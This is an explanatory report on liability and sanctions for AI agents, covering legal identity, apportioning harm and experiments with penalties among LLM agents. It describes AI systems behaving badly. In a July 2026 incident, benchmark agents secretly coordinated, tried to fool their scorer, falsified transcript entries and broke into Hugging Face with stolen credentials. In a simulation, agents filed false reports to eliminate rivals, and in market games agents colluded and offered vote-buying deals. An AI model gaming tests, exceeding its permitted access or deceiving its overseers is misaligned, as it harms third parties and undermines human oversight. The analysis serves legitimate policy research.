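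Any rule that works through people requires thin identity, which means knowing whose agent acted. Without it, a victim can't ask whether that person was negligent, and a regulator can't punish an unlicensed operator. Identifying the model is not enough. The Claude build in the story does not show that Anthropic did anything wrong, since a user is more likely to have caused the trouble. That user may be hard to find. Everyone who runs agents has some reason to keep them untraceable, if only to avoid being sued, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing an identity or setting up a shell company.

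The argument for thick identity starts with the example of an employee who commits a murder at work. Suing the employer makes sense if it ordered the killing, encouraged it or could easily have prevented it. Usually the employer could not have known about the murder in advance, but the employee could have chosen not to commit it. Arbel and colleagues think the same will often be true of AI agents. A careful principal cannot predict every decision its agent makes, and monitoring them all could cost more than the agent is worth. The principal may also be dead, abroad or unable to pay damages. The law would then need to penalise the agent directly, and a penalty that fell on a different agent would not deter the one that broke the rule.

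The case for thin identity is stronger because it doesn't depend on how an agent makes decisions. Thick identity helps only if agents have lasting goals and respond to penalties, and researchers dispute whether they do. The comparison with an employee is also imperfect, because a deployer can rewrite an agent's instructions, take away its tools or replace it. Pressure on the deployer can therefore achieve more than pressure on an employer, but only once the deployer notices the problem. Arbel and colleagues propose a corporation that AI agents run and identified people own.

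### Where the chain to a person breaks

When people delegate work to agents, the agents can cause harm that nobody intended. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several subordinate agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. Under American law, a person is directly liable for copying only if their own deliberate act caused it, and this user only asked for a report. Liability for contributing to someone else's infringement requires knowledge of it, and vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise. The developer can argue that its model has many lawful uses.

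Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the agents' autonomy shields everyone involved from liability. That may be too pessimistic, because a court could decide that a user who could restrict the agent's sources could also supervise it. A log of each handoff would show where the idea of copying first appeared, but a general request would still not be an order to infringe. Contract law is simpler here, because UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes the system's actions to its user.

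Tracing can also fail when someone other than the developer alters a model. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A second company retrains the model, and a third builds an agent on it. If the agent causes harm, each company can blame the other two. An investigator could run the original and retrained models on the same task many times and compare how often each takes the harmful action.

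OpenAI made a similar comparison after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but changed the software and instructions around the model instead of its weights. In preliminary tests, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran in the set-up OpenAI uses for its products. If that result holds up, identifying the model an agent runs on does little to establish who made the harm likely. Outsiders may also be unable to repeat such a test. The independent investigators could not run the research model chiefly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had withdrawn it.

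When the chain of responsibility is unclear, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, so there was reason to blame the driver. But a prosecutor who looks only for a human at the controls will not examine the choices of the people who designed the system.

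Some harms have no single culprit. Several pricing programs may each set a price that looks reasonable, and only the prices taken together reveal a cartel.

### Three agents and one failed server

Suppose a clinic's booking server fails if it receives more than 900 requests a minute. Agents A, B and C, which belong to three companies, search it for appointments at once. A sends 800 requests a minute, B sends 600 and C sends 400. The server fails, and the clinic loses $90,000.

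Courts usually start with the "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Without agent A's requests, the server would have received 1,000 a minute; without B's, 1,200; and without C's, 1,400. It would have failed in all three cases, so no agent counts as a cause under this test, although together they plainly caused the failure. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which many courts follow, avoids this result by treating each of the three as a cause when any two would have been enough.

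The court then has to divide the loss. Under joint liability, the clinic can recover the whole $90,000 from any of the companies, but no more than that in total. Alternatively, the court can assign each company an equal share or a share based on its contribution, measured here by the number of requests.

| Rule | A's company owes | B's company owes | C's company owes | What the clinic can collect if nobody can trace A |
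|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | Up to $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Equal shares | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Shares by requests | $40,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |

Joint liability protects the clinic when an agent is untraceable, but at the expense of the companies that are easy to trace. B's and C's companies would together pay A's share as well as their own. They would therefore have a reason to keep records that could identify A, but A's company would also have more to gain by staying hidden.

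Equal shares require no measurement, but they give nobody a reason to send fewer requests. If C had sent 200 requests instead of 400, its company would still owe $30,000. If shares were proportional to requests, the amount would fall from $20,000 to $11,250. Equal shares also depend on whether the court counts agents or companies. If A's company had used two agents that each sent 400 requests, a court that counted agents would charge it for two of four shares, or $45,000. If the court counted companies, the company would still owe $30,000, but the court would need thin identity to know that both agents had the same principal.

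Another way to measure contribution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that considers every order in which the agents could have arrived one at a time. The server would have failed when the second agent arrived, whichever it was. Each agent comes second in two of the six possible orders, so this measure again gives equal shares of a third, even though A sent twice as many requests as C. When agents do different things, as when one finds a password and another uses it, there may be no common unit like requests to count.

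All three rules also assume that each company did something wrong. If the clinic had told every user that 800 requests a minute was acceptable, all three agents would have obeyed the clinic's limit. The clinic would then have made the mistake, by setting individual limits that added up to more than its server could handle.

### Inferring fault from an agent's conduct

Dividing a loss by fault is harder when the immediate actor is software, which cannot be at fault in the legal sense. Mukherjee and Chang propose an approach called Operational Agency, in which courts treat the system's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of a goal stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for the standard of care. The court then places these findings in a causal graph, a diagram of how people, organisations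 and AI systems influenced one another, and uses it to apportion blame among developers, fine-tuners (who retrain existing models), deployers and users.

In the copyright example, the graph would run from the developer and the user to the main agent, then to the subordinate agents and the copying. The court might find that the main agent gathered everything it could because the developer had rewarded thoroughness and included no copyright check, which would implicate the developer. It would implicate the user instead if the user had switched off such a check. The agent would not be a defendant, because Mukherjee and Chang oppose legal personhood for AI and share critics' concern that it would shield the humans involved.

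In October 2023, a self-driving car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian and then dragged the person while pulling over. Investigators found that the car's sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software had misclassified the collision and carried out a routine manoeuvre. The car's records directed attention to a design decision in a case with no driver to blame. A court tracing harm by an AI agent would likewise need records of what the agent did, what information it had and what instructions it received, as well as documents showing who chose its safeguards. The company being sued may hold most of this evidence.

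Such evidence can mislead. An agent's determined pursuit of a goal does not show that anyone wanted it to use those means. A model that can describe a danger when asked may not have considered it when it acted. After an accident, people also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. And the graph can show that A, B and C all contributed to the server's failure, but not whether to divide the loss equally or in proportion to their requests.

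### Seven hundred agents and one target

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is unusually well documented. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on it, and METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days in total.

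OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit software flaws, and meant them to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

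Many of these agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to fool the program they thought would score them. One that called itself PHASEONE10841 set up the main board on July 8 by asking for help. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to PHASEONE[big], METR's name for a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget.

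PHASEONE[big] organised much of the research into cheating, and while active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to PHASEONE[big]. The agents developed conventions, such as the words HOLD and VETO, to avoid disrupting each other's work, but these did not always prevent conflict. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

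The attack grew out of this research. PHASEONE10841 asked the board for Hugging Face credentials, another agent found some and shared them, and others extended the access. PHASEONE[big] gave some orders but was not one of the attack's main coordinators. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The "but for" test would also be hard to apply here. An earlier message board had been running for about five hours when PHASEONE10841 created the main one, so agents might have organised there instead. Several agents also independently reproduced steps that others had discovered. Removing any one agent might well have changed nothing, although this cannot be tested because the week cannot be rerun.

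Thick identity is no easier to establish. PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big] had the same task, and the second used the first's notes to continue its work. They could count as one agent with a successor instance, or as two agents that cooperated. METR's investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. By then there was no agent to penalise, because all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped running by early July 12. OpenAI could still act against the model, and it stopped all training and use of the model on July 25.

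The agents' motives are also disputed, even though investigators could read their reasoning. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Under Operational Agency, a court would use the agents' goal in place of intent, so it would have to choose between these accounts. In both accounts, nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted the attack, so the agents' goal would be poor evidence of any person's intent. OpenAI's choice of safeguards and its response to earlier warnings would be better evidence.

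### How the investigators found the source

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail without knowing who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events but still did not know which model was behind them, or whether the attacker had used a commercial service or downloaded an open model. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later reconstruction by Hugging Face of about 17,600 actions, which drew on logs the agents had left on an outside system.

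The table follows OpenAI's account of how the two companies made the connection.

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity linked to an ExploitGym run |
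| 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announced that its models were involved |

Hugging Face replied on July 20 that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. With these three matches, the companies could be fairly confident they were investigating the same event. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, singles out this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. The reply came nine days after the break-in began, four days after Hugging Face announced it and one day after OpenAI's alert.

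The alert was partly luck. Agents triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says those agents played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without those attacks, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. On June 27, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists these among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

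### What other victims would lack

One company ran every known agent in the attack and had kept their transcripts, which METR could match with the messages on the board. METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. The results suggested that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. If the agents had belonged to 20 competing businesses, each business would have held only part of the record and had a reason to withhold it.

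Even in this record, about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Agents working for someone who wanted to escape liability might falsify more and do it better. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and says it can't rule out that Sol misled it.

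OpenAI also cooperated by contacting Hugging Face, disclosing its role the next day and giving METR more data when the first set proved incomplete. But it set the dates that METR could investigate and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it. It also admits that it made some editorial decisions to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

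An investigation like this would also be too expensive for a dispute over a $12 item. METR estimates that this one used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

If an attacker ran an open model on its own machines, no outside provider would have transcripts, receive an alert or call the victim. Investigators might then trace the attack to the wrong people. OpenAI's agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and worked through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online. Without OpenAI's records, those users and that customer might have been the only identifiable suspects.

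## Experiments with sanctions among AI agents

In a simulation, researchers can give every agent a fixed identity and record everything it does, so they know immediately which agent broke a rule. This lets them test whether penalties change agents' behavior. In some experiments a central enforcer applies the penalties, and in others the agents have to punish each other.

### Two sellers that divide a market

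In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a central enforcer in a simulated market with two firms and two goods. An AI agent runs each firm and decides every round how much of each good to make, and the price of a good falls as the firms make more of it (Cournot competition). The agents cannot talk to each other, but they can see past prices, quantities and profits.

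The market is modelled on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and its rival's costs are the reverse. With these prices and costs, the firms might prefer not to compete.

| What each firm makes | Price of each good | Each firm's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| About 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other (competition) | 63.33 | 1,444 |
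| 60 units of its cheaper good only (a divided market) | 70 | 1,800 |
| 36 units of its cheaper good and 24 of the other | 70 | 1,560 |

Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by 356 a round, at customers' expense. The arrangement is fragile because either firm could earn another 200 by making 20 units of its rival's good, which would cost the rival 600. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this division of the market collusion, a broader use of the word than the legal one.

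### A published ladder of penalties

The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also included a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. The notice warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions, but nothing happened to a firm that ignored it. In the third condition, software enforced the rules.

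The enforced rules were written as a governance graph, a public list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A program called the Oracle looks for evidence, and another called the Controller applies the penalties. The Controller can make only the moves that the graph lists, and it records each one in a permanent log.

Every round, the Oracle checks the firms' output for four patterns:

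- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction
- their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates the market for a good
- a firm specialises in one good

It uses fixed numerical thresholds and no language model. When the figures cross them, it opens a case, and the firm moves up the ladder.

| Status | What triggers it | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
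| Warning | The Oracle finds evidence of collusion | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | The evidence persists during the warning | The firm loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200 | Two rounds of recovery earn a credit, which lowers the fine by one level |
| Suspended | The evidence continues for a required number of rounds | The firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |
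| Rehabilitated | The firm spends a credit | It regains good standing for a short time | It returns to normal status, or to a warning if the evidence reappears |

These fines are large compared with the gain from dividing the market. A firm that earns 1,800 from a divided market loses 630 to the lowest fine, so division is no longer profitable if the firm expects a fine in at least 57% of rounds. At the highest fine rate, the threshold falls to 20% of rounds.

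Before each decision, each firm received a notice listing its own status, its rival's status and the penalties so far. The notice also advised firms under review to diversify across the two goods. By round 25 of one run, a firm managed by GPT-5 Mini had paid $3,028.20 in penalties and still had no clean rounds.

Researchers were designing systems like this long before language models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recount that work on electronic institutions from around 2000 specified the roles, messages and steps that software agents could use, without controlling how the agents reasoned. A system called AMELI ran such institutions in 2004. Other researchers studied norms that agents learn from repeated dealings with each other, not written by a designer. Detecting violations was already a persistent problem.

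### Enforcement worked and a written ban did not

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three pairings matched a model with itself and three matched different models. Each pairing played 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by combining two measures, concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a good, which is 0.5 if they split the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the goods. They compared both with their levels under competition, because some specialisation is normal when firms have different costs. A run counts as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation is more than 2.5 times the competitive level.

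| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had little effect overall and no consistent effect across models. Grok-4 Fast's mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. With only 15 runs each, changes of this size could be due to chance. In the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might be illegal and later moved towards it anyway.

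Enforcement lowered the mean collusion score in all six pairings but did not eliminate collusion, since no run in any condition scored 0. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it suspended firms 12 times. It rejected another 244 suspension requests because the evidence had not continued for long enough. Firms earned 30 credits and used 24 of them.

The threat of penalties was seldom enough on its own. The notices described the monitoring and the possible penalties, but the software still had to impose penalties in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first penalty took effect around round 5 on average.

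### Firms that learn to pass the test

Concentration and specialisation determine a run's score, but they are also two of the four signals the Oracle penalises. Firms received notices explaining how to improve on both, and the researchers had chosen the penalties in pilot runs partly by whether they reduced severe scores. The experiment therefore shows that agents will spread production across two goods when software fines them for specialising, but it is weaker evidence that they compete harder.

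In the last row of the first table, each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper good and 24 of the other. Customers would pay 70, as in a divided market, and each firm would earn 116 more than by competing. But the run would score 0, because both firms are less specialised than under competition and neither good is more concentrated. The Oracle might detect that the firms' outputs were similar, depending on its threshold, but the score would not reflect this.

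Profits were 16% lower with enforcement than with no rules, which suggests that some of the change was real. But Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the fines themselves, so the fall does not measure how much customers saved. The researchers also acknowledge that firms may learn to satisfy fixed thresholds without competing. Reporting prices and total output for each condition would help settle the question.

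Besides fines, the enforcement condition added a new notice every round with each firm's status and advice on recovering, whereas the written ban never changed. None of the three conditions gave firms the notices without the fines, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from each.

The experiment simplified real markets by having each firm keep the same identity throughout a run and preventing firms from leaving for a market with weaker rules. The first step on the ladder is a warning that carries no penalty, so an agent that could open a new account after each warning could keep breaking the rule without being penalized.

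The enforcer was also designed to see every quantity, apply the same thresholds to both firms and have no stake in the outcome. By contrast, a platform that sells goods in its own marketplace might prefer to suspend a rival. Even an impartial suspension can hurt customers when there are only two sellers. In the example, a firm left alone for five rounds could charge 72.50 for its cheaper good and 77.50 for the other, compared with 63.33 for both under competition.

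### Why agents leave punishment to each other

In *Institutional AI*, software punished firms without either firm paying for the enforcement. Without such an enforcer, agents have to punish each other, and each would prefer that another agent do it.

In a public goods game, seven agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes everything, each agent has 32 tokens at the end. But an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it puts in, so it ends up with 15.4 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them.

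Suppose an agent can spend one token to remove three from another agent. The group then has to spend six tokens to cancel a free rider's gain of 15.4, since five would remove only 15. If the free rider then contributes fully, each of the other six agents gains 4.6 tokens a round. An agent that does all the punishing spends six tokens to gain 4.6 in the first round, so it comes out ahead only if the free rider keeps contributing. The other five gain 4.6 a round without spending anything on punishment.

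Enforcement is itself a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they help provide it. Game theorists call this the second-order free-rider problem. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) models it with players who free-ride, players who contribute, and players who contribute and also pay to fine free riders. Contributors who don't fine free riders earn more than those who do, so punishment tends to die out unless something else supports it.

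This kind of punishment is also wasteful. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that both the punisher and the punished lose, and nobody receives what they lose. In the example, the group spends six tokens and the free rider loses 18, so 24 tokens disappear.

### Models that reward more than they punish

People often punish free riders anyway. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues to test whether language models would too. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of the game above. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without.

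Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding each other. A punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient, and a reward cost one token and gave the recipient one. The agents could not communicate, and the labels identifying them changed every round, so no agent could build up a reputation. Their instructions explained the rules but did not set a goal.

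In the table, reasoning models are those trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 98% | 0.00 |
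| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.57 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.07 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.28 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.24 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.39 | 28% | 0.60 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any reasoning model. In 69% of cases, o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less, and its output gave the reason that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

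Humans punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. Llama contributed about as much as people did but gave roughly 17 rewards for each punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether such models understand deterrence.

The models' earnings suggest that Llama agents punished about as much as o3-mini agents at medium effort. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. If everyone is in the group with sanctions, average earnings are therefore 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus 4 for each token spent on punishment. Llama agents would have earned 51.2 tokens a round without punishment but earned 46.8, so each spent about 1.1 tokens a round on it. The same calculation gives 1.3 for o3-mini at medium effort. Llama's ratio of punishment to rewards is so low because its agents also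 spent around 18 tokens a round on rewards. A small amount of punishment may have mattered, but the experiment cannot show this because it had no version with rewards alone.

Rewards are also harder to sustain outside a game like this one. A threat that works costs little because nobody has to carry it out, whereas a reward is due every time someone cooperates. The game gave agents an allowance to spend on each other, but a company would probably change its agent's instructions if the agent spent most of its budget rewarding rivals for using a server fairly.

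Too much punishment can leave agents worse off than if they had not cooperated at all. Agents running on o3-mini at high reasoning effort earned an average of 36.95 a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

A related experiment produced different results with some of the same models. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview did not cooperate at all in a public goods game with punishment until they could send each other messages, and then cooperated fully. One agent, running on the older model Mixtral, chose not to punish in order to avoid starting a cycle of retaliation. How much these models cooperate evidently depends heavily on how researchers set up the game.

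Agents may also not think of peer punishment when they write their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed which rules to live under. They proposed many penalties, but only ones that the simulation or an overseer would apply. They never proposed that an agent should give up something of its own to punish another. Such rules did appear when the researchers used an evolutionary process to develop them instead.

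### When punishment makes no difference

Peer punishment did not increase cooperation in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft from June. Teo had four agents play a ten-round public goods game, with and without a stage in which they could punish each other at the usual rate of one token spent for every three removed. The agents all ran on Qwen 2.5, in six sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

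In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised the average contribution in the final round from 3.0 tokens to 15.2. With the language models, punishment lowered the contribution at every model size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The largest model contributed 8.01 tokens without punishment and 7.50 with it.

Part of the difference is that the models had less to correct. People's contributions fall over the rounds when nobody can punish, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Even so, every model could have given at least four more tokens, but none did.

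In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The 32-billion-parameter model mainly punished low contributors, as people usually do. Punishing cooperators weakens deterrence in the same way as penalties based on false alarms. Teo found almost no sign that agents were retaliating for earlier punishment, and calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

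Teo's explanation is that these models settle on a way of playing when they recognise the type of game and barely adjust it afterwards. They contributed their usual amount even when told that the round was the last. If Teo is right, the size of the penalty has little effect on how they play.

The evidence comes from only one old family of models. When Teo's software could not read an answer, it recorded a decision not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the data show. Whom they punished also varied with the wording, and Teo treats the pattern as a finding that others need to replicate.

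### An agent with the power to punish

A group can avoid the second-order problem by giving one member the job of punishing. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) studied groups of five agents in which a manager could see how much each member had contributed. Each round, the manager had ten tokens for punishment and ten for rewards. Each punishment token took three tokens from another agent, and each reward token gave another agent three.

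The researchers report that managers greatly increased cooperation among the least cooperative models. Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one. Qwen Plus's rate rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group chose its manager. An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed anything, so these rates don't measure how much agents gave.

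These figures probably overstate the manager's effect on cooperation, because agents in the groups with managers could also message each other, while those in the comparison groups could not. Messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%. Cooperation rates also varied widely between runs under the same conditions. Without a manager or messages, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one set of runs and 55.5% in another.

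Groups that mixed models provide a fairer test because their members could communicate with or without a manager. Six combinations of five models cooperated 99% to 100% of the time under an elected manager. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five combinations that included Qwen and by half a point in the sixth. Enforcement seems to have mattered mainly when a group contained an agent strongly inclined to free-ride, and even then most agents cooperated without it.

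When the manager's job was unpaid, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen offered private deals, such as rewards in return for votes. When it paid five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek V3 and Grok also offered them, and GPT-4o was the only model that never did. Groups running on a single model kept their first manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed theirs in only 4 of 48.

Some agents also kept their promises more often when they could see who was punishing them. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never gave much less than they had promised when the manager's decisions were public, but did so in 2.0%, 2.4% and 4.3% of messages, respectively, when punishment was anonymous. Qwen did so in just over 21% of messages in both settings. The differences for the other three models are small, and Seyedin and colleagues ran only five trials per setting and did not estimate the variation between them.

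### Agents that report their rivals

In another arrangement, agents report violations and the platform imposes the penalty. An agent gives up almost nothing by reporting, which removes most of the reason to leave it to others but also makes false accusations easy.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested sanctions among AI agents in three simulations. Agents advertised products on social media, competed to give the best chatbot answers, or fished a shared lake. Each setting had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims. In the simplest version, any report immediately removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the run.

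Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some of these followed instructions to win at all costs. Others ran on a model that the researchers had trained on harmful medical advice and insecure computer code, both unrelated to the simulations. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general.

The agents trained on harmful material broke the rules more often and also learned to use the reporting system against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. In the advertising and chatbot settings, false reports removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. Some agents explicitly reasoned about eliminating rivals.

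In the fishing simulation, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate. An advertiser gains when any competitor disappears, honest or not. But a fishing agent gains most by removing agents that overfish, so its interests align with the rule. A platform can therefore rely more on reports from agents harmed by the violation than on reports from agents that simply want fewer competitors.

Ye and Steinhardt then had the platform keep a reliability score for each agent and lower it by increasing amounts for repeated false reports. The best version removed half as many good agents as the simple system while removing the same share of bad ones, though no version was best in every setting. A score like this requires the platform to judge which reports are false.

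### Penalties compared with other remedies

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests several of these arrangements in the same simulated market. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of a good it needed raised its payoff by 3, so everyone could gain from trade. But an agent that received goods could keep them without delivering its own.

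The experiment compared eight conditions over 200 rounds while adding more and more disruptive agents. One condition let agents pay to punish each other, and another adapted the governance graph from *Institutional AI*. The other six relied on communication alone, reputation scores, contracts, mediation, freedom to drop trading partners, or a complaints process.

Mediation performed best. It lets two agents hand a trade to a neutral program, which carries it out on terms the group chose by vote. If both do so, neither can take the goods without completing its side of the trade. The strongest attack that Ng and Shen developed lowered honest agents' earnings by 13.3% but did not stop the market from working. Mediation prevents cheating by design, and it succeeded where software could easily carry out the rule. It would not have helped the customers in *Institutional AI*, because carrying out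 trades as agreed does not stop two sellers from keeping prices high.

### Old models and agents without memories

Most of these results come from models that are now well out of date. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiments between January and March 2025, and Teo's Qwen 2.5 models are older still. *Institutional AI* used small, fast models from 2025. Seyedin and colleagues collected their data in June 2026, but the models they tested included GPT-4o and Grok 3. None of these experiments tested penalties on models as capable as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which competed in the vending simulation.

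Studies of newer models mostly test remedies other than sanctions, but they suggest that these models are less generous than older ones. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that eight of nine models defected almost every time in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The exception was GPT-4o. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to Ng and Shen, all of them defected when no formal mechanism was in place, and contracts and mediation reduced defection most. The other two mechanisms tested were repeated play and reputation, so the study does not show how the models would respond to fines.

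A model that calculates its own advantage may be easier to deter than one that cooperates out of habit, because a large enough fine changes the calculation. It may also be better at passing the detector's checks while still breaking the rule. Repeating the *Institutional AI* experiment with current models, and measuring prices as well as specialisation, would test both possibilities.

These results also may not carry over to agents without memory. In each of the experiments with penalties, agents could see what had happened in earlier rounds, so a fined agent could learn from the fine. Many real agents start each task with no record of the last one. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for managing reference works that AI agents edit together, argues that sanctions on such agents serve mainly to contain the damage. A limit on the number of edits slows a harmful agent down, and a suspension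 stops it, even if the agent learns nothing from either. Under the proposal, the agent's operator would be told of more serious cases and could then pause the agent and fix the problem.

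## Penalties for agents and liability for the people behind them

The value of a penalty depends on whose later decisions it can change. If an agent will not remember being fined, the fine can deter violations only through someone else, usually the principal who loses the money.

### What each penalty can change

| Penalty | The loss | Whose later decisions it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited bond | Money deposited in advance | The principal's |
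| Lost reputation | Business the agent would have won under its name | The principal's, and those of customers who now avoid the agent |
| Suspension | Earnings for a fixed period | The principal's |
| Exclusion | All later earnings on the platform | The principal's, when it runs agents elsewhere |
| Retraining | The developer's time, and possibly some of the model's abilities | Those of every agent that runs on the model |
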